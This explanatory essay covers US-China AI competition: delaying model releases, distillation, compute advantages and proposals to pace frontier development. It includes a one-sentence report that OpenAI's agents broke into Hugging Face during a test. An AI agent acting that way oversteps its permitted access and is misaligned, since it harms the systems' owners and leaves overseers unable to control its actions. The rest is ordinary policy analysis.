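Drafting changes what happens when American companies finish their models on time but release them later. Suppose each point of capability is one month of American progress, the best American model is at 100, and the best Chinese model is at 93. American companies then start holding every model back for six months, so the best American model on sale is at 94.

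| | Best American model | Best American model on sale | Best Chinese model | Gap on sale | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 100 | 100 | 93 | 7 | 7 |
| Delay, no effect on China | 100 | 94 | 93 | 1 | 7 |
| Delay, China loses 3 months | 100 | 94 | 90 | 4 | 10 |
| Delay, China loses 6 months | 100 | 94 | 87 | 7 | 13 |

People who fear delays are usually picturing the second row, where China almost catches up with the models on sale. ChinaTalk's illustration is the last row, where Chinese developers have no new models to learn from for six months. The gap between models on sale therefore stays at seven months while the actual gap grows.

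The outcome is more likely to fall in between, because Chinese developers can still learn from an older model. Without drafting, China would stand at 86, and drafting raises it halfway to the best model on sale. If that model stood at 94 and drafting still closed half the gap, China would reach 90, as in the third row. The models on sale would look closer even as the actual American lead grew, making the delay awkward to defend in public.

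Delaying releases also does little to address Amodei's main worries. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Cutting the computing power that companies use would address those worries better, but it would shorten the American lead. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, and each doubling contributes equally, then each adds a little over three months. American companies would lose about that much if they gave up half their computing power. Giving up three-quarters would shorten the lead by 6.5 months, which is nearly all of it as usually measured. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the usual figure to allow for unreleased models.

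American companies are also trying to stop distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Coding is particularly hard to protect because customers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, and a Chinese developer can test that code. If the measures work, the American lead should grow even without a slowdown, and release delays would add less to it because Chinese developers would already be gaining less from distillation.

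### The compute advantage

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the American lead in computing power matters more than the American lead of a few months in models. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

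More computing power lets a company run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Research speeds up by a smaller factor than computing power, since some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5.

An American company could therefore match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29 per cent of its own computing power (1 ÷ 3.5). If it used 57 per cent, twice what the Chinese company has, it would work about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese company and its lead would still grow, while the rest could be used for safety, security and serving customers. Under Amodei's rule, slowing down uses up the lead, but on Parrack's figures American companies could slow down a long way before losing any of it.

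America could also run far more AI than China. Suppose it has nine units of computing power to China's one, and each country uses half a unit for research. America then has 8.5 units left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. That advantage would matter a great deal in military and commercial competition even if the two countries' models were equally good.

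Parrack adds that pacing might not slow companies much anyway. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. Pacing would also give companies time to protect their models from spies. Without that protection, China could close much of the gap overnight by stealing them. The theft argument applies to all the companies, whereas the argument about setbacks relies mostly on OpenAI's problems that summer.

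### How the estimates could be wrong

Parrack considers three serious objections: China might pool its computing power when America could not, export controls might fail, and America might accidentally lose its lead.

Four Chinese companies of the size Parrack assumes would together have slightly more computing power than one leading American company. Chinese companies showed little sign of pooling their chips in 2026, but their government could order them to do so faster than anyone could build new chip factories. The American government could respond by pooling its own companies' chips, though it would have to overcome their rivalry and perhaps competition law.

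The estimates of computing power also count different things, so they imply leads of different lengths. IFP's conversion turns a 16-fold advantage into a 13-month lead, a nine-fold advantage into about ten months, and Parrack's 3.5-fold advantage per company into only about six. If Parrack's ratio is the relevant one, chips alone explain almost the whole observed lead, and drafting has done little to shorten it. China would then lose much less from an American slowdown than ChinaTalk expects.

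Chinese developers might also get more out of each chip than their American rivals. ChinaTalk doubts this, because American companies can run more experiments and probably have the best researchers. It accepts that Chinese developers have found important ways to save computing power, but these spread to American companies too.

China might get around export controls, or a president might relax them. IFP's conversion implies that China would gain about three months each time it halved the American advantage. The November rule on overseas data centres suggests that officials thought the earlier controls had a serious gap. The same week, Trump told Fox News that America might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

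Critics are most persuasive about what would happen if America lost its lead. If AI systems increasingly build their successors, which Amodei believes has already begun, whoever is ahead may pull further ahead. A government that noticed its mistake six months late might not be able to catch up by speeding up again. America would still have more chips, and it could build on Chinese models as long as Chinese companies published them, but a Chinese company with the best model would have much less reason to publish it. This is a good argument against a long slowdown that nobody monitors, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few weeks, after which companies and governments can measure the gap again.

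### How large a lead would be enough?

Nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how big a lead America needed before slowing down. Qian concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Fear of China also comes from its electricity, talent and factories, so a bigger lead in models might not reduce that fear. Qian worries that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. One way to get further ahead is to let AI improve itself faster, which is what Amodei wants to slow down.

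In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what leading means: in which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Amodei's goal of a lead "as large as possible" doesn't resolve any of these questions.

It would be more useful to decide on the precaution first and then work out the lead it requires. Three extra months of testing would require a three-month lead, plus a margin for measurement error. By that standard, the lead in 2026 was already big enough for modest precautions. Qian would presumably answer that frightened people will always want a bigger margin. Trump's refusal to slow down while ahead supports this, although he dislikes most AI regulation anyway.

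Amodei had moved some way towards this view by 30 November, when he published a second essay. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he now argued that America had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it had other ways to restrain China. He backed three bills to tighten the chip controls. He still opposed a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

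The second essay proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop a more advanced one. If each wait stopped all progress for 90 days and China did not slow down, two waits would shorten the American lead by about six months. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

Anthropic began a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment and moved more than 100 employees from improving its models to safety and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, and Anthropic accepted the delay without an agreement with Beijing. OpenAI,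 a much closer competitor, had already slowed down twice that summer and autumn, which may have made the decision easier.
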